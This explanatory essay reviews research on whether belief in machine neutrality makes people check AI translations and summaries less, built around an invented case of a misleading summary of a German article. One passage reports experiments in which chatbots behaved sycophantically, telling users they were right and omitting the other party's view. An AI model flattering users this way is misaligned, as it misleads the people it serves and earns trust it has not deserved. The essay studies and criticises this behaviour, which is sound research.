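# The belief that machines are neutral, and how carefully people check AI translations and summaries

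## The question and the terms it needs

AI-mediated information is information that an AI system has translated, summarized, selected or rewritten before it reaches a reader. The neutrality assumption is the belief, held by many people, that machines are impartial. This belief may make people check AI-mediated information less carefully than they would check a person's work, but that remains a hypothesis. Psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists have tested parts of it, and several of the most direct tests do not support it in its simple form.

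An invented case helps to separate the parts of the hypothesis. Ruth runs a small printing firm in Leeds and buys most of her paper from a mill in Saxony. A German local newspaper publishes a long article on the mill's future. Ruth cannot read German, so she runs the article through a machine translator, pastes the English text into a chatbot and asks for a summary. She reads the four-sentence summary and then has to decide whether to look for another supplier.

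Two things have gone wrong by then. The newspaper wrote "das Werk schließt eventuell", meaning that the mill may close. *Eventuell* looks like "eventually" but means "possibly", and the English version has "the mill will eventually close". That is an error, a false or mistranslated statement, and anyone who knows both languages can put a finger on it. (A good current system would probably avoid this particular trap, which catches most English learners of German, but subtler ones work the same way.)

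The other fault is an omission. The article split its space equally between the owners, who blame energy prices, and the works council, the elected body that represents the staff, which says that the mill is profitable and that the owners are moving its orders abroad. The summary reports the energy prices without error but includes nothing from the works council. If the chatbot's summaries regularly keep the owners' account and drop the staff's, they have a slant, meaning a consistent lean in selection, emphasis or wording, which can be present even when every statement is true. People also slant information on purpose. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved and leaves out that most did not.

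A human translator would probably have questioned *eventuell*, because a later sentence in the article says the supervisory board will vote in March, and boards do not usually vote on a settled closure. Ruth could have noticed the same conflict in the full English text, but the summary omits the vote, which was the last clue available to someone without German. The summary also omits the paragraphs about the works council. An editor would have asked what the staff think, and Ruth can find out without knowing German by scrolling up to the translation she pasted in a minute ago.

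### Four links

The hypothesis is a chain, and in Ruth's case it runs like this:

1. She notices a sign that a machine was involved. It may be an AI label (a notice that AI produced or helped to produce a text, which says nothing about bias) or simply the chatbot window.
2. She takes the machine to have no side, interests or slant.
3. She therefore checks less than she would have checked the same text from a human translator or journalist.
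4. She accepts the error and the slant.

Any of these can be true without the others. People miss many signs, and a sign that Ruth does notice may instead lead her to believe that machines are rigid and lack judgement. This belief is the negative counterpart of the machine heuristic, the shortcut "a machine did it, so it is objective and accurate". Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review findings that people often discount an algorithm's advice after seeing a few errors, but sometimes prefer it to human advice in analytical tasks because they think it more objective. Ruth may also believe that the chatbot is perfectly fair and check anyway, because half a year's paper supply depends on the answer. Or she may skip the check and lose nothing because the summary happens to be right.

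A study in which people accept a wrong AI summary therefore shows little more than the last step in the chain. They may have accepted it for reasons unrelated to neutrality, and they might have accepted the same words from a journalist. The hypothesis is about a difference between AI and human sources, so testing it requires a human baseline.

A neutral machine can still mistranslate *eventuell*. Believing that the machine is neutral gives Ruth a reason to stop looking for slant, but no reason to expect fewer mistranslations. The belief would make her check less for errors only if it also led her to think the machine was more accurate, and experiments would need to test whether it does.

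### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Studies in this area measure three different things, which readers and sometimes writers of the literature confuse. Stated trust is an attitude, measured by the rating Ruth gives on a questionnaire. Reliance is following the output, as when she reads that the mill will close and calls another supplier. Scrutiny, or checking, is whatever she does to find out whether the text is right, such as opening the source, comparing versions or asking a German speaker.

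People's trust in a chatbot may not predict whether they check its answers. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students in technical subjects, to rate on a five-point scale whether they generally trust the chatbot's answers and whether they double-check information before acting on it. Two-thirds said they double-check. If trust replaces checking, people who trust the chatbot more should report checking less, but the correlation was .01 (95% confidence interval −.15 to .17). When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same rating to every item, it moved to −.12, still not distinguishable from zero, though there could easily be a weak link between trust and checking. Each rating also comes from a single question, and the one about checking records what people say they do.

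Another measure is how often people visibly check or challenge an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify each user's next message after an answer in two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and kept 368,644 replies in which the user was reacting to something checkable. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. One human coder reviewed samples of the replies that the model had classed as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten. The figure leaves out checks made outside the conversation, so someone who used a search engine, found the answer correct and carried on counts as having accepted it. The collections also contain no human-written answers to compare with.

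People can also rely more on a source they trust less. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more, largely because nobody judged them for asking it. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is. It can also be hard to tell whether someone relied on AI, because, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, a person's choice can agree with the AI's advice without being influenced by it. If Ruth had been planning to change supplier since the summer, her phone call isn't evidence that she relied on the summary.

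### Shortcuts and effort

Researchers often use the heuristic-systematic model of persuasion to explain how a belief about a source could reduce checking. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) describes two modes of thinking. In systematic processing, a person attends carefully to the available information and reasons about it. In heuristic processing, the person notices an easy cue, such as a speaker's credentials, and applies a learned rule such as "experts know best". "Machines have no side" would be a rule of the same kind.

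Two principles govern which mode people use. The least effort principle is that, other things equal, they prefer the cheaper one. The sufficiency principle is that they want a certain degree of confidence in their judgement and will work until they have it:

confidence gap = desired confidence − actual confidence

If a shortcut closes the gap between people's actual and desired confidence, they stop there. Otherwise, they go on to the effortful mode if they can. Raising actual confidence therefore reduces scrutiny, while raising desired confidence increases it.

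The founding experiment shows the second half of this. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a persuasive message with either six arguments or two, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some people expected to discuss the topic at a later session, so it mattered to them. They changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than two, and likability made no difference. Among people who expected to discuss a different topic, opinion change depended on likability instead.

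The mill matters to Ruth, which raises the confidence she wants. The chatbot's apparent impartiality may raise the confidence she already has, before she has weighed any claims. Whether she scrolls up depends on the gap between the two. Other cues can also invite this shortcut. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to AI and lists fluent language and an authoritative tone among them. It adds that checking can itself become a habit that takes little thought, so a reader who makes little effort may still be checking.

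People also choose which mental shortcuts to use. Chaiken and Ledgerwood note that someone defending a cherished position may invoke "experts know best" when the expert agrees and use a different rule when the expert does not. Similarly, a reader who sides with the owners might find the chatbot's neutrality especially convincing in this case. The belief in neutrality would then be partly a result of liking the summary, not just a cause of it.

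### Weighing the speaker

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for managing the risk of being misinformed by others. They call the activity of these mechanisms epistemic vigilance. It is compatible with trust, just as pedestrians can walk calmly through a crowd because everyone watches everyone else's path a little. They watch more closely only when someone lurches. People can be vigilant about a message's content or its source. A reliable source must be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Sperber and colleagues regard the speaker's interests and honesty as a bigger problem than competence, since other people are mistaken about as often as we are but have their own reasons to mislead us.

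Not everyone accepts that people are this watchful. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants learned supposed Hopi vocabulary ("A Monishna is a star") and saw each statement marked true or false. They tended to remember false statements as true if something distracted them at the wrong moment. Gilbert concluded that people believe first and examine later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the falsity of a sentence about a Monishna has no consequences for anybody. When other experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. If Sperber and colleagues are right, Ruth's watchfulness will depend a good deal on whether she cares about the mill.

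There is good evidence that people apply the test of motives to human advisers. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 Americans imagined, among other things, that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a credit card, and that the adviser would receive a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. The larger the bonus, the less they believed that the card was good for them, and the discount was smaller when the adviser seemed to care about them. The researchers model the adviser as maximizing a mixture of two rewards:

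joint reward = *λ* × (listener's reward) + (1 − *λ*) × (speaker's reward)

Here *λ* runs from 0, for a purely selfish adviser, to 1, for a purely altruistic one. A large bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence about the card.

The experiments did not involve machines, but the equation can be applied to the neutrality assumption. Suppose Ruth thinks the chatbot has nothing to gain, so the speaker's reward is zero. There is then no selfish explanation for its output, and she should give the output full weight as long as *λ* is above zero. But if the chatbot does not care about her either, *λ* is also zero. The joint reward is then zero whatever the output, so the output carries no information about what is good for her. The lack of a motive to mislead is therefore a reason to believe a source only if the source has some motive or mechanism to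 inform. Sperber and colleagues' definition has the same consequence, because a speaker can fail the test of benevolence through indifference as well as malice, and a reader who trusts a machine because it wants nothing has not applied that test.

Skipping it matters because slant does not require a motive. Ruth's summary left out the works council whether or not anyone wanted it to, and a reader who looks only for motives would miss the omission. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, makes a related argument about language models in education. A reader can judge a human speaker by reputation, past record and personal gain. A chatbot offers little of this, so readers imagine a speaker based on its fluent and confident prose. Some will imagine an expert. Others, who have reason to be suspicious of experts, will imagine someone they distrust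 and reject sound claims as a result. The argument is theoretical so far, but it is a reason to doubt that machine text makes every reader less careful.

### Four reasons not to check

Suppose Ruth does not scroll up. The neutrality assumption is only one of at least four possible explanations. Each suggests a different remedy, so experiments can tell them apart by testing the remedies.

| Why she does not check | How she might put it | What should make her check more, if this is the reason |
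|---|---|---|
| The machine seems impartial | "It has no stake in the mill." | A warning that its summaries lean one way |
| The machine seems accurate | "These tools get it right." | Seeing it make a mistake |
| Checking is costly | "I have ten minutes before a meeting." | A link straight to the relevant paragraph |
| She is unable to check | "I don't read German." | A bilingual colleague |

In the heuristic-systematic model, seeming impartial and seeming accurate both raise actual confidence. They therefore lead to the same behaviour, and an experimenter who only counts clicks cannot tell them apart. The effort of checking falls under the model's least effort principle, and inability falls under its condition that effortful thinking requires the means to do it. Ruth's lack of German is an inability that explains why she missed *eventuell*, but it cannot explain why she missed the works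 council.

Belief in AI's impartiality has serious rivals as an explanation for why people don't check its output, including the difficulty of checking and trust in the AI's accuracy. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the chatbot answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address, so a user who wanted to check often had no link to start from. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking with an AI. Trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance on it, with a modest standardized coefficient of .209. This result concerns whether people followed the AI's advice and doesn't show how much they checked it.

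The remedies in the table can also change more than the belief in neutrality. A reader who learns that a chatbot's summaries lean one way may well conclude that its facts are unreliable too, and start checking for that reason. To isolate the belief in neutrality, an experimenter has to measure separately how fair and how accurate readers think the machine is, and then observe how carefully they check its output.

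## Why machines look neutral: the machine heuristic and how it is measured

The second link in the chain is the machine heuristic, a belief about machines in general. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, described it in 2008 in work on how young people judge what they read on websites. Researchers have since applied the idea to news bots, fact-checkers and chatbots, though not always with the same meaning.

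### From cue to judgement

Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, starts from the difficulty of telling who is speaking online. A friend forwards a story from a newsgroup, where a stranger had posted it from a newspaper's site, which had it from a wire agency. Few readers will weigh every layer, so they go by surface features. The model's name lists four kinds: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Each affects the reader in the same way:

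1. The technology can do something, such as pick news stories.
2. This ability puts a cue in front of the reader, such as the words "selected by computer".
3. The cue brings to mind a rule that the reader already holds.
4. The rule colours the reader's estimate of how good the content is, and so how credible.

The original machine heuristic is the rule that a machine picking stories "must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". It does not cover factual accuracy.

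Readers apply a stored rule only if they notice the cue while judging, the rule comes easily to mind, and it fits the occasion. The first condition fails most visibly. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, gave 820 Americans a news story under the byline "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter" or "Blake Campbell, reporter". Afterwards, no more than 53% of readers given no advance notice could say which kind of author the story had, compared with about 98% of those whose instructions had named the kind of author before the story appeared.

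Sundar insists that the rule, once active, can either produce a snap judgement or steer a careful reading, which complicates the hypothesis about checking. Ruth might believe the summary of the mill article without a second look because a machine wrote it. She might also read it closely but assume it is impartial, and since it doesn't mention the works council, conclude that the staff had nothing to say. An experimenter who timed her reading would count her as careful in the second case.

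The 2008 account rested on thinner evidence than its later influence suggests. In a 2001 experiment, Sundar and Clifford Nass showed people identical online news stories and said they had been chosen by news editors, a computer, other users or the participants themselves. Readers rated the stories as higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. Sundar proposed the machine heuristic after the fact, writing that it was "probably" the reason. But as Waddell points out, the computer had no such advantage over the editors in credibility, liking or representativeness. Readers liked the stories best when they thought other users had chosen them, and few people would call other users impartial.

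Sundar also expected a human-like interface to weaken the machine heuristic, because the reader would respond to it as a social presence. People should then rely on the heuristic less with a chatbot, which holds a conversation. *When the source is a bot*, an interview study of people who used both Bing Chat and Google, has the opposite result. About a dozen participants relied on the heuristic when they judged the chatbot's answers, and nobody did so with Google's results, which they scrolled through and compared. One participant explained his trust in the chatbot: "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" Another said they had never thought to open the sources that the chatbot listed.

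The researchers classed these remarks as expressions of the belief that machines are more objective than people, but the remarks sound more like trust in the machine's knowledge. Neither speaker mentioned taking sides or having a stake in the matter, and both could easily have said the same about a knowledgeable person with strong political views.

### What the questionnaires ask

The same blurring appears in the questionnaires. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), an experiment on video recommendations, used three statements: that machines are more objective than humans, that they make better ethical decisions, and that their decisions do not harm others. The statements' Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was only .56, and researchers usually want at least .7. Evidently, someone can think machines are objective without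 thinking they are ethical.

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, set out to define the concept and build a validated scale for it, and ended with two sets of measures. The first is seven statements that reflect how strongly a person holds the heuristic, so the answers should correlate. The second is six groups of words that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. These combine to form a person's view of machines but need not correlate, so someone can find machines fair but inexpert. "Fair" comes closest to the neutrality assumption and "expert" to a belief in accuracy, while "rigid" and "superfluous" belong with the heuristic's negative counterpart.

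The seven statements do not distinguish between those ingredients. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) adapted them for a debate with a chatbot. One adapted statement was "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs", and another rated AI above people as a partner for such discussions. The answers were almost perfectly consistent with one another, with an alpha of .97. But someone who thinks the chatbot is well informed and someone who thinks it is impartial could both agree with every statement, so a high score shows that a person prefers the machine for the job but not why.

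Two other measures explicitly mention the qualities. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, asked Germans how well four adjectives describe an AI performing a task. Waddell asked participants whether they agreed with two if-then statements about news.

| Measure | What people rate | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
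| *Are you aware of what you are watching?* | Machines are more objective, more ethical and harmless | A mixture that hangs together poorly |
| Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle | AI is "unbiased", "error-free", "objective", "accurate" | Neutrality and accuracy, averaged |
| Yang and Sundar, as Ballot and colleagues adapted it | AI is better than humans at the task, and I trust it more | Preference for the machine, for any reason |
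| Waddell | If an algorithm wrote the story, it must be objective and free of bias | Neutrality alone |

Only the measure in the last row isolates the belief that the hypothesis depends on. Waddell's sample tended to disagree with that belief, with an average of 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the wording is strict. A reader may think that algorithms are usually less biased than reporters and still not agree that a story *must* be objective because an algorithm wrote it.

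In a 2019 experiment by Liu and Wei that Waddell reviews, readers rated news as more objective, but its author as less expert, when they thought a machine rather than a person had written it. A questionnaire that asked only about "credibility" would have combined these opposite effects and might have shown no difference. This may partly explain why a 2020 meta-analysis of 12 experiments, which Waddell also cites, found no overall difference in credibility between human and automated news.

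### Less biased than whom?

When experimenters ask about bias directly, readers often see the machine as a fairer writer than a human. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) compared political news by human and AI journalists. Its participants felt more positive towards the human journalists and trusted them more, but saw the AI journalists as less biased. This complicates the hypothesis, because if people can see a machine as neutral and still trust it less than a person, its perceived neutrality gives them no obvious reason to check its work less.

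This experiment is based on the hostile media effect, in which partisans on opposing sides each tend to see the same news report as slanted against them. Readers in the experiment found stories and outlets less credible the further the outlet was from their own politics. A machine byline might reduce this suspicion because there is no reporter to suspect, and some experiments support this. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023), as summarized by Waddell, found that readers of news about abortion perceived less hostile bias when they believed a machine had written it, because the source seemed less biased. In Waddell's own 2019 experiment with political stories from Fox News and MSNBC, a machine byline made the news seem less biased, which in turn made it seem more credible. In a companion test on fiscal politics, only strong conservatives saw less bias, and only when a machine and a human shared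 the byline.

Waddell's 2025 experiment was meant to clear up such inconsistencies. He varied the byline, whether readers were told about it beforehand, and whether the story was divisive. A weather report either gave temperatures or added that they were evidence of climate change. A stock market report either gave prices or credited President Biden's policies with the rise. The hypothesis predicts that the machine's advantage should appear when the author is known and the topic is divisive, but it did not. Readers rated the bias of the machine's story at 3.11 out of 7 and the human's at 3.22, a difference well within what chance could produce, and making the story divisive did not change the comparison. Of eleven ratings, only authenticity and trustworthiness differed reliably, and both favoured the human.

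The discrepancy may arise because readers see a machine as neutral mainly when they compare it with a human they already suspect of bias. Waddell left off the name of any news organization so that readers' feelings about it would not interfere, and Blake Campbell was an unfamiliar name. The 2019 stories came from channels that half of Americans consider partisan. Waddell did not test this explanation, so it remains a guess, but it would fit the hostile media effect. It would also mean that the neutrality assumption is partly a belief about journalists.

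People can also see a machine as less neutral than a person, as Ballot and colleagues found. They recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a COVID-related conspiracy theory that they believed. The final sample was 554 people, including a control group that chatted about the fire service. Everyone in the debates talked to the same language model under the same instructions. Some knew that it was an AI, and others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants rated how far their partner's position rested on objective analysis and how far bias influenced its reasoning. Those who knew they were talking to an AI rated it as less neutral than the others rated their supposedly human partners, by about half a standard deviation.

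This large difference is the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. The model also reduced confidence in the conspiracy theory nearly twice as much when it was presented as human. Ballot and colleagues mention some reasons for caution. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and the remaining participants may be unusually easy to convince. The three human roles may also have seemed unusually neutral, in which case the gap would reflect how people see those roles as much as how they see AI. And the model was told to write in a human-like tone under both labels, which may have clashed with what people expect of a chatbot. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that reliably makes machines look impartial.

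### The other half of the stereotype

Sundar's group now describes the heuristic as double-edged. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* summarizes an experiment in which Mengqi Liao, Sundar and colleagues showed 291 Americans six headlines in simulated social media posts. Some posts carried a label from an AI fact-checker and others from human fact-checkers. Labels that marked a post as false came with contradicting evidence, a note on suspicious wording, or no explanation.

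Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers equally. They assumed that the AI was objective and accurate but distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and the two views cancelled out. Consistent with this, they trusted AI more to scan the text for telltale signs, and people more to piece together evidence from several sources.

A null result for the AI label therefore does not show that readers have no views about machines, because they may hold two strong opposing beliefs that cancel out. This possibility also makes the theory harder to refute. If readers trust the machine more, the positive heuristic was stronger; if they trust the human more, the negative one was; if they trust both equally, the two balanced. The theory is informative only when researchers measure both beliefs separately and use them to predict whether a particular reader will trust the machine or the human more.

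*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) studied content moderation, or deciding which posts a platform should remove, and found that people who distrusted other people were more positive about machines. Fear of AI, political ideology and being a heavy, confident user of technology also helped to predict whether someone would apply the positive or the negative version of the machine heuristic. The link with distrust is what we would expect if machines look neutral mainly in comparison with humans people distrust.

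Holding the negative version of the heuristic doesn't protect a reader against slant. If Ruth believes that a chatbot is rigid and lacks judgement, she has reason to doubt that it understands what matters in a labour dispute. But she can easily mistake its rigidity for even-handedness, since something that only follows rules seems unable to take a side.

### The chatbot that agrees

Some users call a chatbot objective while it is taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much, on requests for personal advice. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose cases in which the forum had decided that they were, but the models still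 said the user was not in the wrong about half the time.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% higher on having been in the right. They also rated its answers higher in quality and trusted it more. Its answers mentioned the other person less often and gave less consideration to that person's point of view. These omissions slant the answers in the same way that leaving out the works council slants Ruth's summary, but here the slant favours the reader.

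Cheng and colleagues give examples of users who described the AI as objective. The examples show that people make this mistake, but not how often. They also suggest an explanation other than the machine heuristic. People may go to a chatbot for an unbiased view, hear that they were right, and take that as proof that the view was unbiased. The belief in neutrality would then come after the agreement, as we would expect from Chaiken and Ledgerwood's point about people choosing convenient rules. In Ballot and colleagues' debates, the model argued against what people believed, and some of them may have called it biased because it disagreed with them. Disagreement can't be the full explanation, because opponents presented as human also argued against them and were judged more favorably.

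### Cause or correlate

A correlation between people's questionnaire scores for the machine heuristic and their favourable ratings doesn't show that the belief caused the ratings. In *Normalizing AI*, for example, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet, true or false, in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible and objective and less biased, and the claim as more accurate. Whether the profile was human or AI had no significant effect in the full sample.

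Half of these people were looking at a human journalist. Believing that machines are objective should not make a human journalist seem objective, so the score may partly reflect a general readiness to trust or a habit of ticking high numbers. Jung and colleagues found a difference between the human and the AI profile among people who scored high on the heuristic, as the theory predicts, but this came from a post hoc analysis of part of a small sample. They use the term "evanishing effect" for the overall pattern, in which people recognize whether a source is human or AI but no longer rate it differently for that reason.

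A common way to test for a cause is mediation analysis, which splits the influence of a label into steps. If the byline works through the heuristic, then

indirect effect = (effect of byline on belief) × (effect of belief on credibility)

In Waddell's data, agreement with the heuristic was 0.20 points higher with the machine byline, a difference that could be due to chance, and each extra point of agreement went with 0.10 points more credibility. Multiplying the two gives an effect on credibility through the heuristic of 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, which is practically nothing. Waddell concluded that the heuristic may no longer describe how people read the news.

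However, this may not be a fair test of the theory. In Sundar's account, the rule is already stored in memory, and the cue only brings it to mind. Seeing a machine need not raise Ruth's opinion of machines in general, just as meeting a doctor need not strengthen a person's belief that experts are reliable. Waddell acknowledges that agreeing with a rule is different from using it, but he measured agreement because he doubts that people can report on a process they are mostly unaware of.

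A better sign that people use the heuristic would be that the belief makes a difference when the cue is present but not when it is absent. Sundar and Kim (2019), in a paper also called *Machine Heuristic*, found this pattern when 160 people made airline reservations with a machine or a human agent. Participants who more readily thought of the rule that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people were more likely than others to give the machine their credit card details, but no more likely to give them to the human. General trustfulness would have made them more likely to share the details with either agent.

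This is the strongest evidence that the heuristic has an effect, but the study was about security and measured how people disclosed information, not how they checked for slant. Sundar and Kim also measured people's existing beliefs rather than manipulating them, so some other trait that goes with trusting machines, such as long experience of booking online, could explain the result. To settle the question for Ruth's case, an experimenter would have to ask people well beforehand whether they think machines are fair, then give them the same slanted summary, labelled as the work of either an AI or a human editor. If the neutrality assumption is at work, people who think machines are fair should open the source less often than others when the summary is credited to the AI, and equally often when it is credited to the editor. Asking afterwards is no substitute. Ballot and colleagues found that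 people who endorsed the heuristic saw the AI as more neutral and changed their minds more. But they measured the heuristic after the debate, and they admit that people may have scored it low because the AI had just attacked their beliefs.

### Has the belief worn off?

The only repeated population survey among these studies stops in 2023. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle asked representative samples of about a thousand German adults how far they agreed that AI is unbiased, error-free, objective and accurate, first in March 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in summer 2023. Agreement fell slightly, too little to matter much in practice. Because the four adjectives make up one score, the decline could reflect news of chatbots' factual mistakes as easily as doubts about their neutrality. In the 2023 sample, 49% said they had never read a text by an AI, so many were rating their idea of AI rather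 than their experience of it.

Although the same respondents had called AI-written news objective, they preferred a human author to an AI on all 18 news topics they were asked about, and no more than about a fifth preferred the AI on any topic. Their preference for humans was clearest for opinion, health and politics. If readers mainly wanted impartiality, an impartial writer should be most welcome in politics.

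Since then politicians and commentators, above all in the United States, have argued about whether chatbots lean to the left or right. The four adjectives can't measure the effect of this debate, since people might consider an AI unbiased in general but distrust it on immigration. Ballot and colleagues think that people may have grown warier by the time of their experiment because of disappointing experiences, bad press and awareness that chatbots can manipulate. They also doubt that people apply a rule about news recommendation systems to conversation, and suggest that people may have formed new rules for language models. The participants were vaccine sceptics who had just been in an argument, so their ratings are a poor guide to public opinion. Tracking it would take repeated surveys, which Ballot and colleagues call for.

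A controversy over partisan chatbots could also divide people over whether machines are neutral, without lowering the average belief that they are. In experiments that Ballot and colleagues review, Republican partisans saw news and fact-checks credited to AI as less biased. These readers tend to distrust journalists, but they are also the audience for complaints that chatbots lean left. Whether a machine still looks neutral to them will depend on whether they distrust journalists or chatbots more.

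## When checking pays: errors, slant and the reader's decision

The third link in the chain is from believing that a machine has no side to checking its work less. Checking less isn't always a mistake, because checks take time and mostly find nothing, and anyone who checked every sentence of a summary would do better to read the original. To judge whether Ruth is careless, we need some idea of how much checking would be sensible for her. The small model below illustrates this with invented numbers, and readers don't have to think this way for it to be useful.

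### The checking inequality

The model has four quantities:

- *p*, the chance, in the reader's opinion, that a claim is wrong
- *d*, the chance that a check finds the fault if there is one
- *L*, the loss from accepting a wrong claim
- *c*, the cost of the check

A check does some good only if the claim is wrong and the check exposes it, and then it saves the whole loss. It costs the same either way. So a check pays when

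*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that a check takes Ruth 2 minutes, that acting on a wrong claim would waste an hour, and that her checks catch four in five errors. She should then check any claim she thinks has more than about a 4% chance of being wrong (2 ÷ (0.8 × 60)). If she believes that 3% of the chatbot's claims are wrong, she expects a check to save 1.4 minutes on average and take 2, so she skips it. But if 10% are actually wrong, a check would save 4.8 minutes on average. Her reasoning is sound, but her false belief about the error rate makes her lose an average of 2.8 minutes on each claim she doesn't check.

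If she can't read the source language and a check finds only one fault in ten, the threshold rises to 33%. Not checking is then reasonable unless she thinks a third of the claims are wrong, whatever she thinks of machines. But if a wrong claim would lose her ten hours, the threshold falls to about 3%, even when a check finds only one fault in ten.

The neutrality assumption affects the model through *p*. A reader who is certain that machines are neutral sets *p* to zero for slant, so no check for slant is worth doing, however quick or reliable.

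Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models researchers who face a flood of papers that take little effort to write and can ignore, verify or trust each one. When checks can miss errors, the condition for verifying a paper instead of trusting it is the inequality above. Because researchers in the model can also ignore papers, they check only authors of middling reputation. They use the best authors' papers without checking and ignore the worst authors' papers. A warning that lowers Ruth's opinion of the chatbot could therefore make her check its summary or throw it away.

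*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. A worker who finds an error must redo the task and may get it wrong, so finding the error saves less than the full loss. In this model, a tiny difference in checking skill can determine whether a fully rational worker checks. So two groups in an experiment may check at very different rates even if their beliefs differ only slightly. The paper also separates the worker's loss from the employer's. If Ruth's assistant read the summary for her but her firm bore the loss, the assistant would have less reason to check than Ruth would like.

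### Do people weigh the costs?

There is experimental evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes and how much they gain from it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. The researchers measured how often participants accepted its wrong suggestions.

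People accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions as the mazes got bigger. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze, which let people see when it ran through a wall, made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and helped less. When the researchers coloured the illegal part of the route blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

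In the inequality, a highlighted route makes checking easier and more likely to succeed, and a bonus raises the loss from being wrong. Not every explanation makes checking easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, notes that links to sources do, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete.

The maze studies show that people check less when checking is harder, even when they have heard the same things about the machine. An experiment on neutrality therefore has to make the AI's text and the human's text equally easy to check. The maze studies did not test the neutrality assumption and weren't intended to. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of the experiment by withholding the AI's accuracy and avoiding any human-like presentation. They had no condition in which the suggestions came from a person, and a maze has no opposing sides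 for a suggestion to favour.

### What a wrong belief costs

The inequality treats a check as something a reader does or doesn't do, but a reader also decides how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If a fault takes *κ* minutes to find on average, then *V* minutes of checking will find it with probability

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

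The first minutes of checking are the most useful. In Lijo's example, a fault takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, while missing it means losing 600 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts are faulty. Above that rate, the ideal checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are faulty and less than one minute when 1% are.

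Someone who knows the error rate and checks optimally therefore ends up with errors in the same 0.85% of finished drafts whether the AI is mediocre or good. A better AI saves that person time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is so good that they stop checking altogether. So people who check AI less as it improves may be behaving sensibly.

Underestimating an AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it by the same factor. If the AI errs in a tenth of drafts and the worker believes it errs in a hundredth, the worker saves about 12 minutes of checking on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, counting missed errors. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer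 checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer's instructions stated the costs explicitly, so the result is weak evidence about people, who seldom know either the costs or the error rate.

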